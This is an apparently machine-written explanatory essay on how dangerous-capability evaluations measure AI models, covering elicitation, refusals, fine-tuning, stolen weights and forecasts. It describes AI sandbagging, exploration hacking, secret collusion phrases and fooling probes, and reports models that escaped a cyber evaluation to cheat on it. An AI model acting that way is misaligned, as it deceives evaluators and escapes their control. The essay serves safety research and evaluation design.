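# What dangerous-capability evaluations try to measure: what an AI model could do if it tried, what later tools could draw out after release, and what current tools can elicit

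## Three questions behind the claim that a model can or cannot do something dangerous

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or can help a person do it. Most of these tests cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, or a model's ability to operate on its own outside its developer's control. AI companies, government institutes and independent testing groups run them before a model's release and sometimes after it. The model is nearly always a large language model, which learns from an enormous body of text to produce more text, and can also write code and operate software.

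According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, a capability becomes dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. Evaluators therefore have to name the harm, the people who would cause it and the obstacle the model would remove for them.

Evaluators who study misuse rely on three main methods, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). In automated tests, the model answers questions or works through multi-step tasks on a computer. One test, VCT, has 322 questions written by virologists about laboratory know-how. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to get harmful help out of the model. In uplift trials, one group works with the model and a control group works without it. The choice of method matters a good deal. CSIS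 cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial of mid-2025 models, with 153 participants in a real laboratory, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work.

*DeepMind model evaluation for extreme risks* describes two kinds of test that researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere proposed in 2023. Dangerous-capability evaluations test what a model is able to do, and alignment evaluations test whether it is inclined to use those abilities for harm. Developers would use both when deciding how to train, deploy and secure a model. Usually the developer sets a threshold in advance, then releases the model, adds safeguards or withholds it, depending on the result. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse,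 Galeev and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to open-weight models, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine their output) anyone can download, run and modify. They propose a green zone in which the developer publishes the weights, a yellow zone of staged or restricted access, and a red zone in which the developer suspends release.

Success in one of these tests shows that the model can do the task. Failure is much harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or it may have declined the task, had poor tools, or received a badly worded prompt. Elicitation is evaluators' term for getting a model to show what it can do, and the elicitation gap is the difference between what the model showed and what it could have shown with better elicitation.

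### Versions of a model

Developers build a model in stages, and an evaluator can test it at more than one stage. A base model has finished pretraining, in which it learns to continue text, but has not yet learned to follow instructions or to refuse. Given a question about breaking into a server, it may produce more questions of the same kind. A helpful-only model follows instructions and does not refuse, so it attempts the break-in. The deployed model is the version users reach. Its developer has added safety training, which makes it decline or avoid harmful requests, and often other safeguards such as filters and account monitoring.

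A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request, whether or not it could have carried it out. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that refusals can come from the model's own training or from a separate program that detects a harmful topic and sends a stock reply. They add that developers often train for helpfulness and refusal together, so a helpful-only model may not exist until someone deliberately makes one.

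Fine-tuning and scaffolding also change how well a model performs. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data or tasks, such as a few hundred solved hacking exercises. Scaffolding is software that lets the model do things like run a command, read the output, take notes and try again. The effects can be large. On a mixed set of fairly easy agent tasks, METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's training of GPT-4 after pretraining had raised performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's additional work on prompts, tools and extra computation raised it by another 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

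### What "cannot" might mean

If an evaluator reports that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, the report could mean any of three things, each of which answers a different question.

What would the model achieve if it were trying to succeed? This is its capability if trying, and it matters where the threat is a model acting against its developer, perhaps by planting flaws in code it writes for the company. The threat is no longer purely hypothetical. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, obtaining information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. A refusal is very weak evidence that a model lacks this capability, because a model that declines a task when a user requests it might still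 do it in pursuit of another goal.

What could others get from the weights, now or later, once the developer no longer controls them? This question applies when a developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them, since nobody can recall them afterwards. Tse and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could extract through fine-tuning, but can judge a proprietary model as the developer deploys it. Not every attacker needs the skill to fine-tune, because one competent team can remove the safeguards and republish the model for ordinary users to download. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), misuse evaluations work only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Open or leaked weights largely remove that advantage. For this question, a refusal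 counts as an obstacle that the new holder of the weights can probably remove.

What can people get from the model with the methods and access that exist today? This is the model's currently elicitable capability, and it is a suitable measure when the developer controls the service and the threat comes from its users. The developer can then watch accounts, change filters, rerun the tests and withdraw the model. Refusals count in the model's favour only to the extent that they hold up against jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a model to answer what it would normally decline. Many users will try them.

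### One model, four figures

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tests one model on 40 cyber tasks and sets the danger threshold at 20 tasks solved (50%). The deployed model solves 2 (5%). A helpful-only version with today's best scaffold solves 12 (30%), and after fine-tuning on similar tasks it solves 18 (45%). Forecasters expect that in two years, with better tools and training methods, the same weights will solve 26 (65%).

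The 5% figure is relevant to whether the developer should offer the model to the public through its own service. How strongly it supports doing so depends on how the testers got it. If they only gave the model each task and recorded the reply, the figure describes users who accept a refusal. If they spent weeks attacking the safeguards and still got 5%, the developer has a much better case, though Bowen and colleagues caution that even this result is only a lower bound on what an adversary could do, because jailbreaks keep changing. The figure gives no support for publishing the weights, because anyone who has them can remove the refusals.

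The 30% result lets the developer open the service without relying entirely on the safeguards. If a new jailbreak defeated every refusal, users would have roughly the helpful-only model, which is still 20 points below the threshold. Bowen and colleagues argue more generally that if a model shows no dangerous capability before its safeguards are added, weak refusals need not block deployment, though they are a warning about later, more capable models. The 25-point gap between 5% and 30% can't be attributed to safety training alone, since the scaffold may also have changed. The 30% result also doesn't cover a service that lets customers fine-tune the model.

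How an evaluator treats refusals can be enough to move a score across the threshold. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) classes ethical refusals as "spurious" failures, meaning that a little more training would probably fix them. It allows the evaluator to fix the refusals and rerun the task, patch the individual failure, or count the run as a success. Suppose 28 of the deployed model's 38 failures were refusals. Counting them all as successes gives 30 tasks out of 40, or 75%. Rerunning the tasks with the helpful-only model and the best scaffold gives the 30% already reported. Both procedures follow the guidelines, but the first gives a cautious upper bound and the second a measured score, and a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell which it is.

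The 45% figure applies to customers who can fine-tune the model and to a thief who steals the weights this week. It is two tasks below the 50% threshold. If the 40 tasks are a random sample of the attacks that matter, the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 40), or about 8 percentage points, so the developer has no good statistical grounds for saying that the true figure is under 50%. This evidence might justify a closely monitored fine-tuning service, but it does not justify publishing the weights, and the forecast strengthens the case against publication.

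The 65% forecast matters most for decisions that the developer cannot reverse. Copies that people download today will still exist in two years, and so would a stolen one, which is a reason to spend money on security now. The forecast is a poor reason to close the hosted service, because the developer can repeat the tests as tools improve and restrict access before the score reaches 50%. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Redwood Research argues that a developer whose software stays secure on its own servers can test at intervals and respond, but that no team of testers can stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community" working on published weights. The forecast could be wrong, and it leaves out what attackers already have. If other models with freely available weights already score 65%, publishing this one adds little of what Tse and colleagues call marginal risk.

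None of the four figures shows what the model could do if it tried. The three measured scores come from people pushing the model towards goals they chose, and the forecast extrapolates from those scores. If the model held back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, what it could do if it tried could be well above 45%. Redwood Research also mentions less sinister reasons for a low score, such as an aversion to harmful tasks that survives helpful-only training, or a habit of imitating how humans would approach a problem when another approach would work better. The scores could also overstate what the deployed model can do, because fine-tuning may have taught the test copy skills that the deployed copy lacks, and a deployed model acting on its own might not have the best scaffold. And a test suite built around attacks on outside networks gives only indirect evidence of whether a model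 could slip flaws into its developer's code unnoticed.

### Where the distinction comes from

In March 2024 Google DeepMind published dangerous-capability evaluations that it had tried out on its Gemini 1.0 models. They covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (roughly, whether a model could spread and keep itself running) and self-reasoning. DeepMind ran the tests in January 2024, a month after releasing the models. It found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs. It also hired eight forecasters to predict, among other things, when later models would reach certain thresholds.

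The company had tested models that had already been through safety training. In an online exchange with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, a critic asked why it had not also tested base models, since safety training might hide an ability without removing it. The dispute was about which version of a model to test and did not distinguish among a customer, a thief and the model itself, so it is at most a precursor to the three questions. Those questions are a way to sort the literature, not an established scheme.

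Parts of the scheme also appear in the METR guidelines from the same month, which give three reasons for testing more than the model as it stands. Someone may fine-tune the model if its weights are public or stolen, or if employees can modify it; many users will try many prompts and tools; and a developer may have adjusted the model to fail the particular tests. The first two reasons correspond closely to capability after release and currently elicitable capability. The third concerns a developer gaming the tests, which is a different worry from a model with aims of its own.

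Redwood Research comes nearest to separating the three questions. It distinguishes elicitation that bounds what human adversaries could do with a model from elicitation that bounds what the model might do by itself once deployment brings out behaviour that testing did not. It also distinguishes fixed deployments, which it concentrates on, from those in which tools keep improving. Together, the two distinctions yield all three questions.

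Other authors use a single division, which can be too coarse. Bowen and colleagues compare models before and after safeguards. They use the same "before" result to judge jailbreaks, fine-tuning services, theft and open release, though they grant that better prompting or scaffolding could raise that result. In the invented example, the "before" category would include 30%, 45% and 65%, which fall on both sides of the danger threshold.

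## The case for measuring what a model could do if it tried

Suppose a company wants a model to write and review its code, but worries that the model could slip security flaws into it. Before deployment, testers ask the model to hide a flaw in a sample program. It declines, or makes a clumsy attempt that a reviewer catches at once. The company has learned something about the risk from its users, since a user who made the same request would probably get the same result. But it has learned very little about what the model might do for its own reasons, because hiding the flaw served no aim of the model's own. If the model understood that this was a test, it may even have had a reason to fail, because a high score could lead the company to restrict or retrain it.

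Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis*, notes that sandbagging matters more when the danger is the model itself than when it is misuse. If testers are about as good at getting dangerous behaviour out of a model as the people they worry about, their result is accurate for those people, even if the model could do much more. But a model acting on its own doesn't need anyone to draw the ability out, so the same result could understate the risk.

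There is a good reason to want to know what a model could do if it tried, but it is less clear what would count as trying for a language model, or how anyone could measure it.

### What trying means for a model

According to one old analysis of human ability, a person can do whatever they would do if they tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this to language models. They begin by asking whether an imaginary man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct answer could be luck, so he has to be right reliably. Kevin might also fail in bad light despite having the ability. And he might get every vase right without it, because he has seen them all before and memorised their labels.

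Memorisation is a problem for the definition that Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners use, on which a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. They add a clause, so that a model can do a task if there are background conditions (a prompt, a sampling method, a set of tools) in which its output reliably succeeds when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. The added clause serves as the test of whether the model is trying. It requires no will or intention, and Harding and Sharadin are happy to call today's models non-agents.

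An evaluator can test whether an output is directed at a task by changing the input. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question is reworded as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model told to always answer 57 fails the first check, and a model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second. Neither check requires a correct answer, so a model can count as trying to add even if it gets the sum wrong.

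The evaluator then discards every output that was not an attempt, including refusals, and scores the rest. In the invented example of 40 cyber tasks, the deployed model solved 2, failed at 10 and refused 28, so it scores 2 out of 12, or about 17%. It would score 5% if refusals counted as failures and 75% if they counted as successes. Harding and Sharadin warn against confident claims when a model tries only a narrow range of the questions. This looks like such a case, because the model tried only 12 of the 40 tasks, and those may well be the ones that seemed most innocent.

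Harding and Sharadin also apply their analysis to safety training through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human preferences between outputs steer further training. They argue that it mostly lowers how often a model tries to do harmful things and leaves its success rate when it tries about the same. Asking a model to reason step by step raises its success rate without changing how often it tries. A perfect external filter changes neither, so the model keeps its ability, much as a vase in bubble wrap is still breakable.

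Harding and Sharadin raise a difficulty for their own view. If safety training worked perfectly, no prompt could make the model try to produce hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. They mention a possible fix, which requires that some suitable action be practically available to the model and measures availability by the probability the model gives to outputs that would count as that action. This doesn't solve the problem for a model with aims of its own, because the action might have negligible probability in every test and a high probability in the one situation where it is useful.

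Sandbagging causes a more practical problem. Suppose a model adds correctly and then adds one, so that it answers 58 to 23 + 34 and 59 to 24 + 34. Its answers change when the numbers change but not when the wording changes, so it passes both checks in Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test, and the evaluator wrongly records a sincere but failed attempt at addition. Their definition still handles this case correctly, because "adding and then adding one" explains the outputs better than "adding" does. They accept that behaviour alone will sometimes not settle which explanation is best, and that evaluators may have to look at the computation inside the model.

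### Tasks that people can check but cannot do

Another approach is to train the model until it gains nothing by holding back. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Carl Shulman. Testers have a computer that they don't know how to hack, and making a blue banana appear on its screen requires hacking it. The model could do this but would rather do almost anything else. Can the testers train it to produce the banana?

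Carlsmith hypothesizes that, with rare exceptions, if a model that is not wildly superhuman can do a task, and people can check whether it has done it, existing training techniques will probably get the model to do it. If this is true, testers can measure how well a model could hack, or do many other tasks, if it tried, even when the model is working against them. The hypothesis does not cover tasks that people cannot check. A model might have excellent ideas for making AI safer, but testers who cannot tell which ideas would work can only reward the ones that look good to them.

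The main argument for this measure is that the network already contains the knowledge, and training changes the network directly. Shulman contrasts this with a communist spy on the Manhattan Project, whose supervisors could offer praise or a salary but could not adjust the spy's brain each time it did something helpful.

The main counterargument concerns tasks that the testers cannot do themselves. Testers who cannot hack the computer cannot write a demonstration for the model to copy. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successful behaviour that occurs, so a model can leave it nothing to reward by deliberately failing every attempt at the blue banana. This is called exploration hacking. One commenter on Carlsmith's post compared it to avoiding a nicotine addiction by never trying nicotine.

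Carlsmith describes one reason a model might not risk sandbagging. It may not know which tasks the testers can do, especially if other AI systems help them. If it fails on purpose at a task they can demonstrate, they can train it on the demonstrations, which may change the motives it was protecting. Carlsmith points out that the model's uncertainty about the testers does much more to prevent sandbagging here than the training itself. Testers would then have to guess what the model believes about them before they could trust a low score.

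Another commenter gave a case in which the model would have little doubt. Suppose copies of a model share a secret phrase that signals when to rebel. Testers could check a guess by showing it to another copy and watching what happened. But the model can be extremely confident that no human knows the phrase, and to keep it secret, the model only has to make its probability of outputting the phrase negligible.

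Carlsmith was "pretty unsure" whether the hypothesis is true. Redwood Research's later analysis, *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, is no more certain. It predicts that training will easily stop sandbagging in some domains but offers little hope of stopping it in others. Researchers have since tried to test the question on models that they trained to hide an ability.

### Drawing out an ability and teaching a new one

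A critic in the comments objected, more basically, that the hypothesis is either false or empty. Papers tended to count a model as capable of a task if a little fine-tuning would get the model to do it. Under that definition, the hypothesis means only that training can elicit whatever training can elicit. To support the objection, the critic listed seven cases in which a test fails and a later attempt on the same model succeeds.

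The cases differ in how much of what the task needs the later attempt supplied. An attempt that supplied little drew out an ability the model already had, while one that supplied a lot taught the model something. The right-hand column applies this distinction to each case.

| How the later attempt succeeds | Drawn out or taught? |
|---|---|
| Someone spends the same time on prompts and finds a better one | Drawn out, unless the prompt contains the solution |
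| Both testers use prompts, fine-tuning and step-by-step reasoning, but only the later one succeeds | Depends on what was in the later tester's training data |
| On a model that cost $100 million to pretrain, $1,000 of fine-tuning gives 50% success and $1 million, with more data, gives 95% | Quite possibly taught |
| A second $1,000 run, with better data, goes from 50% to 95% | Mostly drawn out, if the dataset is small |
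| GPT-4 fails with existing methods and succeeds with those of 2033, using the same data and similar computing power | Probably drawn out, though the new method may supply a lot |
| An expert reads the model's failed attempts and puts guidelines in the prompt | Partly taught |
| Another AI system writes the guidelines | Partly taught |

Another commenter proposed a definition to avoid this circularity. A model is capable of a task if it would start doing it after fine-tuning on a small set of demonstrations, at most about 1,000, written by people who know how to do the task but have not tailored the data to the model. The dataset can be hypothetical. Some future models might be able to interfere with their own training, which researchers call gradient hacking. If such a model is well described as having goals, it counts as capable of a task if it would do the task when that served its goals.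 People "can get" a model to do a task if some method would work within a large budget, say 1% of the cost of pretraining.

This does make the hypothesis informative about the blue banana. The model is capable because it would learn quickly from 1,000 demonstrations that skilled hackers could write. The testers are not skilled hackers and have only the screen to go by, so it is an open question whether their training would work. For tasks the testers can do themselves, the reasoning is nearly circular again, since they can write the demonstrations and the definition then nearly guarantees that training will work.

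Under the proposal, the $1 million run does not count against the hypothesis, because testers may spend exactly that much, 1% of $100 million. The critic thought that the second $1,000 run probably would count against it, since a modest dataset did what the first team had failed to do. The proposer replied that it would count only if the first team had made a serious effort, with competent people and something like $1 million, because cheap attempts fail for many mundane reasons. The same reasoning applies to GPT-4 in 2033. If a thorough early effort failed and a cheap later one succeeded, that counts against the hypothesis. If the later effort was expensive, it may have given the old model abilities that it could never have used on its own behalf, however motivated it was.

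The definition has problems of its own. The proposer pointed out that testers may want to check a thousand separate abilities, which at 1% of the pretraining cost each would cost ten times as much as pretraining the model. The hope is that training the model thoroughly on ten of them would stop it from holding back in general. The result of fine-tuning also depends on how the data is formatted, according to *Thoughts on the Nature of Capability Elicitation via Fine-Tuning*, an essay that grew out of a failed attempt to recover GPT-3.5's chess ability. So for the same model and task, 1,000 demonstrations may be enough in one format but not in another. Human demonstrations may also show the wrong approach for a model. Redwood Research notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did.

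Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as strictly a new model, but they accept that if fine-tuning takes very little computing power compared with the original training, its success is indirect evidence that the old model had the ability. They suggest that the computing power required could measure how hard the ability is to elicit. That seems more useful than a cut-off at 1,000 examples, because it gives readers a number and lets them decide how much is too much.

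Evaluators can also avoid tuning a model to the test itself by improving prompts and training on one set of tasks and measuring performance on another. Beth Barnes, who co-founded METR, describes this method in Daniel Filan's interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. With 50 tasks, evaluators might tune on 10 and test on the other 40. Ideally, the tuning tasks differ from the test tasks about as much as the test tasks differ from the real threat. METR could not do this when it first tested GPT-4, because it had no access to fine-tuning. Its testers instead patched failures by hand. They gave the model a hint while it dealt with a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit, and had a person act as its web browser. Barnes says that this was not very rigorous, and that the TaskRabbit episode was never meant to demonstrate a capability.

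The seven cases also show that the three questions can't be ranked from low to high in a way that always holds. One ranking would put what people can elicit today at the bottom, what others could get after release above it, and what the model could do if it tried at the top. A model that can produce the blue banana and successfully hides that ability fits this ranking, but other cases don't. Where an expert's guidelines made the difference, people can get the task done today, while the same model working alone would have no guidelines and might fail however hard it tried. An old model with the tools of 2033 might also do things it could never have done on its own.

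In the invented example, fine-tuning raised the score from 12 tasks out of 40 to 18. If the model could already solve the extra six and fine-tuning only drew that ability out, the deployed model might solve all 18 when it had a reason to. If fine-tuning taught the model to solve them, 12 is the better estimate of what the deployed model could do.

### Standing in for people and standing in for the model

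In Redwood Research's post on elicitation, Josh Clymer treats a capability evaluation as a way to put an upper limit on how much harm particular models could do in a particular deployment. For a model that writes code, the harm might be the number of backdoors it inserts each month. Testers build a similar task, get the highest performance they can on it, and extrapolate to the real setting. To elicit that performance, they need a stand-in at least as dangerous as whatever it replaces.

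Clymer uses the term "human-bounding elicitation" for having a red team stand in for human attackers. Judging whether the team is good enough mostly means comparing its labour and skill with those of the attackers. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and its members are probably more skilled.

In generalization-bounding elicitation, testers use a model to represent how the deployed model would behave at its worst. Clymer's example of a full evaluation is *Adaptive Deployment of Untrusted LLMs Reduces Distributed Threats*, in which a red team prompted models to plant backdoors while other safeguards tried to catch them. The testers have to argue that they have thought of the ways a model might underperform and that their methods would remove them, since there is no head count to compare.

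Clymer thinks that using a helpful-only model partly solves the problem of models holding back. Helpful-only training will probably remove a reluctance that appears across many kinds of request, as a general aversion to harm likely does. Strategic sandbagging could be much narrower. Suppose testers randomly split ten dangerous tasks into five for fine-tuning and five for testing, and the model does badly at one of the test tasks, colluding with another AI system. The testers can't conclude that it is unable to collude, because it may have held back on that task alone, and fine-tuning on the first five wouldn't have removed that behaviour. A random split would solve this if there were thousands of tasks like collusion, but there may not be.

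Sandbagging has risks for the model too. Holding back on a few tasks may make its scores on them look oddly low, while holding back on many makes ordinary training more likely to remove the behaviour. Clymer expects these risks to help evaluators most where they already know roughly what scores to expect. They help little with unfamiliar skills, such as altering its own internal activity to fool a probe, because nobody knows what a normal score would be.

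Some abilities may also be impossible to elicit because developers can't train directly on the tasks that require them. For example, a future model might be able to learn on the job for a month, having learned how from training tasks that lasted days. If developers can't train on month-long tasks, they may have no way to get a model that isn't trying to show this ability. Such designs are hypothetical, but a model like this could be highly capable if it tried, and even an unlimited fine-tuning budget might not reveal that.

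### Abilities that a model cannot call on

Barnes questions whether every hidden ability deserves this much attention. In the interview, Filan imagines that GPT-4 knows how to make a supervirus but plays a pleasant character who would never make an effective one, until something convinces the character that it is the right thing to do. Barnes is not very worried about this, because agents typically work through many steps in many separate stretches of text, and a model that only occasionally happens to reach its full ability will get most of those steps wrong.

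A simple calculation supports her argument. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and at each step the model has an independent 50% chance of being in a state where it can succeed. It completes the attack in about one of every thousand attempts (0.5 to the tenth power). If the state instead lasts once it begins, the model completes the attack in about half of its attempts.

That difference explains one of the exceptions Barnes allows, in which a model in the dangerous state knows how to prompt itself, or other copies, to stay there. Another is an ability so extreme that using it once would be catastrophic. A third is theft of the model, because the thief could train it to use the ability every time. Barnes adds that if developers see the behaviour even once and can reproduce it, they can train the model to show its full ability. She was more worried that evaluators would be careless in their elicitation.

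I think the objection narrows the measure without defeating it.

If a model has aims of its own, the abilities that matter are those it can use when it needs them. A skill that appears only at random when the model works on its own doesn't qualify, even if a human user can bring it out every time with a clever prompt.

Barnes also thought it implausible that the public models of the time, GPT-4 and its contemporaries, were sandbagging on purpose. They would have had to scheme silently, within the computation for a single word or so, when they could not reason nearly that well at length in writing. She expected deliberate sandbagging to become more plausible in later models. She would be more reassured by a dataset that a model cannot learn even with fine-tuning, on some judgement that the dangerous task clearly requires, such as whether a strategy is promising or whether it is time to start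 again. But when people can collect a reasonably large dataset of this kind, models usually learn to do about as well as humans.

### Capabilities as dispositions

Most of these methods try to get the model to do the dangerous task or something very like it. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) want evaluators to infer the ability from a wider pattern of behaviour. They argue that a capability is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. We can call a glass fragile without breaking it, but to measure its fragility we have to find out how its chance of breaking changes with the force of the blow.

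They write the probability of a behaviour v as p(v | π, θ), where π stands for features of the situation and θ for properties of the system. Some features of the situation make a task harder, such as the number of steps in a cyberattack. Others change the incentive to do it, such as a sympathetic reason for the request or a sign that someone is watching. A capability is a disposition that varies with the demands of the task, and a propensity is one that varies with the incentives. To measure arithmetic ability, for example, an evaluator would vary the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying, and plot how the success rate falls.

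Voudouris and colleagues think that an ordinary benchmark score doesn't measure a model's capability. They compare it to dipping eight improvised indicators, including a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand, into a cup of tea, getting a reaction from five, and reporting the tea's temperature as 62.5%. The number goes up when the tea is hotter, but it also depends on which indicators happened to be available.

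Voudouris and colleagues also criticize item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that some evaluators use to improve on simple averages. In its simplest form, a system with ability θ solves an item of difficulty b with probability exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b)), and evaluators estimate θ and b from a table of successes and failures. The objection is that this is circular when difficulty just means that systems tend to fail. This matters for dangerous capabilities when models refuse to answer. If every model in the sample refuses the same virology questions, and the evaluator marks refusals as failures, the questions will get high difficulty estimates even if the models could answer them.

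They propose instead to fix the scale of difficulty before testing anything. Evaluators could then measure a model on harmless tasks that make the same demands as a dangerous one, and extrapolate from the results, as engineers do when they estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 95% of harmless software problems with five dependent steps, 80% of those with ten and 50% of those with fifteen. If it then solves only 10% of cyberattack tasks with ten steps, the evaluator has reason to suspect that it is holding back, and can use 80% as a rough estimate of the share it could solve if it tried.

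This is probably the best argument that people can measure what a model could do if it tried, since it doesn't depend on the model cooperating on the dangerous task. The model does have to try on the harmless tasks, and it might hold back there too if it recognised their purpose. The larger problem is that the scales don't exist yet. Voudouris and colleagues offer toy illustrations but no measurements, and they say nobody knows which features of a cybersecurity task make it hard for a language model. Until someone does, the gap between 80% and 10% could mean that the model held back, or that cyberattacks are difficult in some way that counting steps doesn't measure.

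## The case for measuring what others could draw out after release or theft

Someone who holds a copy of a model's weights can train away its refusals, choose its tools and keep working on it for years. So a developer deciding whether to publish the weights, or how closely to guard them, needs to know the most dangerous capabilities anyone will ever draw out of the model. A test before release can only show what one team has managed to draw out so far.

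### Why the figure can only rise

Let Mₜ stand for all the methods that people know at time t, including prompts, tools and ways of training. Let S(m) be the share of a fixed set of dangerous tasks that the weights solve when someone uses method m. The most that anyone can achieve at time t is

Cₜ = max S(m), over all m in Mₜ.

People keep the old methods when they invent new ones, so the set of available methods, Mₜ, grows, and the capability those methods can draw out of a given model, Cₜ, never falls. A developer can offset any rise in Cₜ on its own hosted service, but not for copies of the model on other people's computers.

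Harm need not rise with Cₜ, because defenders learn too. An attack on hospital software that would have worked in 2026 may fail in 2028. But the developer can't control how quickly hospitals update their software, and for some threats there is much less that defenders can patch.

Testers don't know Cₜ even for the present, because they have tried only some of the methods in Mₜ. This is why *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* treats test results as lower bounds. Testers have no principled way to tell when they have reached the maximum. For example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one benchmark's buffer overflow flaws at first, and 71% after another team gave it new scaffolding.

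Testers' advantages over ordinary attackers, such as access to a helpful-only model, mostly disappear if someone steals the weights. A developer whose safety argument relies on those advantages therefore has to show that theft is unlikely.

### The stolen-weights argument

In an online exchange in early 2024, one commenter described how an accurate test could lead to a disaster:

1. A developer tests a new model with the best elicitation available, and the results are not alarming.
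2. Because of those results, the developer guards the weights less closely than it would guard a dangerous model.
3. North Korea steals the weights almost immediately.
4. Over the next two years, elicitation gets much better.
5. North Korea's copy is now a substantial risk.

The measurements in this story were all correct, but the developer made the mistake of using a figure for the present to decide how well to protect a file that would stay useful for years.

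Developers tie security to test results. *The Evals Gap* (2024), by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, cites Anthropic's policy at the time, which required many safeguards and security measures for a model that crossed a certain capability threshold. Apollo Research expected that these could take significant time to put in place. A developer that starts the work only after an alarming result may finish too late to protect the models it already has.

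According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, experts in 2024 believed that a determined state could steal the weights of leading models, and might already have done so. It is less clear that a state would steal an unremarkable model. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests that a thief might get only one chance, because companies would tighten their security afterwards. A thief in that position would do better to wait for a stronger model. But Banerjee would not be surprised if attackers had many chances, since security is hard, in which case they would have little reason to wait.

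A state also has to want the model's abilities. It already employs skilled people, and using them may be easier than spending heavily to elicit abilities from a model that is no better than they are. That changes if the model can do the work cheaply at a scale no human team could match, even if it does each task less well.

### Whether experts can already get close to the ceiling

The commenter who described the theft was answering someone more optimistic about testing, who thought that people make too much of the difficulty of prompting, given how well fine-tuning draws out abilities. Testers could ask a specialist in the dangerous field and a specialist in language models to write worked solutions together, in a style that suits the model and using tools where helpful. They would then fine-tune the model on these solutions and let it attempt each task many times.

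If a model succeeds on 10% of independent attempts at a task, its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Testers who count a task as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeds have already allowed for a patient attacker who can recognise a success.

The optimist thought that attackers using a hosted service would need a lot of trial and error to beat the testers, and that the developer would probably catch them at it. With open weights they could experiment unobserved, but the optimist expected the best open models to remain well behind the best closed ones. Suppose the gap is equivalent to a tenfold difference in training computation, and better scaffolding is worth only a fivefold increase. Even with that scaffolding, the open models will do no more than the closed models have already done in tests, so the world will have had some warning. The argument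 weakens as the gap narrows, and the optimist accepted that it would start to fail if the best models were open.

Neither point applies if the weights are stolen. The thief has the leading model, so the gap between open and closed models gives no warning, and the developer can't watch what happens on the thief's computers. The commenter who proposed this scenario agreed that testers could fairly easily keep up with people misusing a hosted service. The disagreement was over whether today's best fine-tuning would still look good several years later.

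Neither was certain. The optimist expected elicitation progress to slow soon enough for large safety margins to cover it, but conceded that later improvements that take few resources were probably the main weakness of any plan to stop at a red line. If a model turns out to be over the line after people have started using it, someone has to persuade them to delete it, which is much harder than halting a training run.

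### One team against everyone who comes later

Redwood Research says that no test team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, partly because a team has less talent and time. Apollo Research compares the problem to jailbreaking. Developers try hard to jailbreak a model before release and presumably find it difficult, yet users had jailbroken almost every recent model within hours or days of its release. A few evaluators with a deadline face the same disadvantage when they look for dangerous capabilities.

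The community would have an advantage because it has more teams, even if the test team were just as skilled as everyone else. The invented model solves 45% of 40 cyber tasks after fine-tuning, and the danger threshold is 50%. Suppose many equally good teams each fine-tune it once, and their results vary around 45% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points because they choose different data and settings. If the results are independent and normally distributed, the best of 10 teams will on average reach about 53%, the best of 100 about 58% and the best of 1,000 about 61%. Real teams copy one another's choices, which reduces the spread, but they also build on the best published result, which raises the average.

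Chapman (2024) made a similar argument from chess experiments in *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*. Chapman argued that a fine-tuned score depends so much on the format of the data that one team's result is very weak evidence of the best that many teams could achieve by trying different formats in parallel.

Commenters on *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* thought the title was too strong. One suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service adjusted only a small set of extra parameters, and that this explained much of the weak performance. Another pointed out that small changes to any fine-tuning setup can greatly affect the result, so the format might not be the cause.

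If they are right, the chess results are weaker evidence about formats, but a single careless run is still poor evidence of a model's limits. A careful team can recover part of the community's advantage by trying many setups itself, but it cannot try methods that nobody has invented. For instance, Redwood Research notes that fine-tuning may need more examples than testers have, and a later method might teach a model the same task with far fewer.

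The gap may also shrink if future models are good at long tasks from the start and depend less on special tools, which would leave outsiders less to add. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* raises this possibility but calls it a very uncertain prediction.

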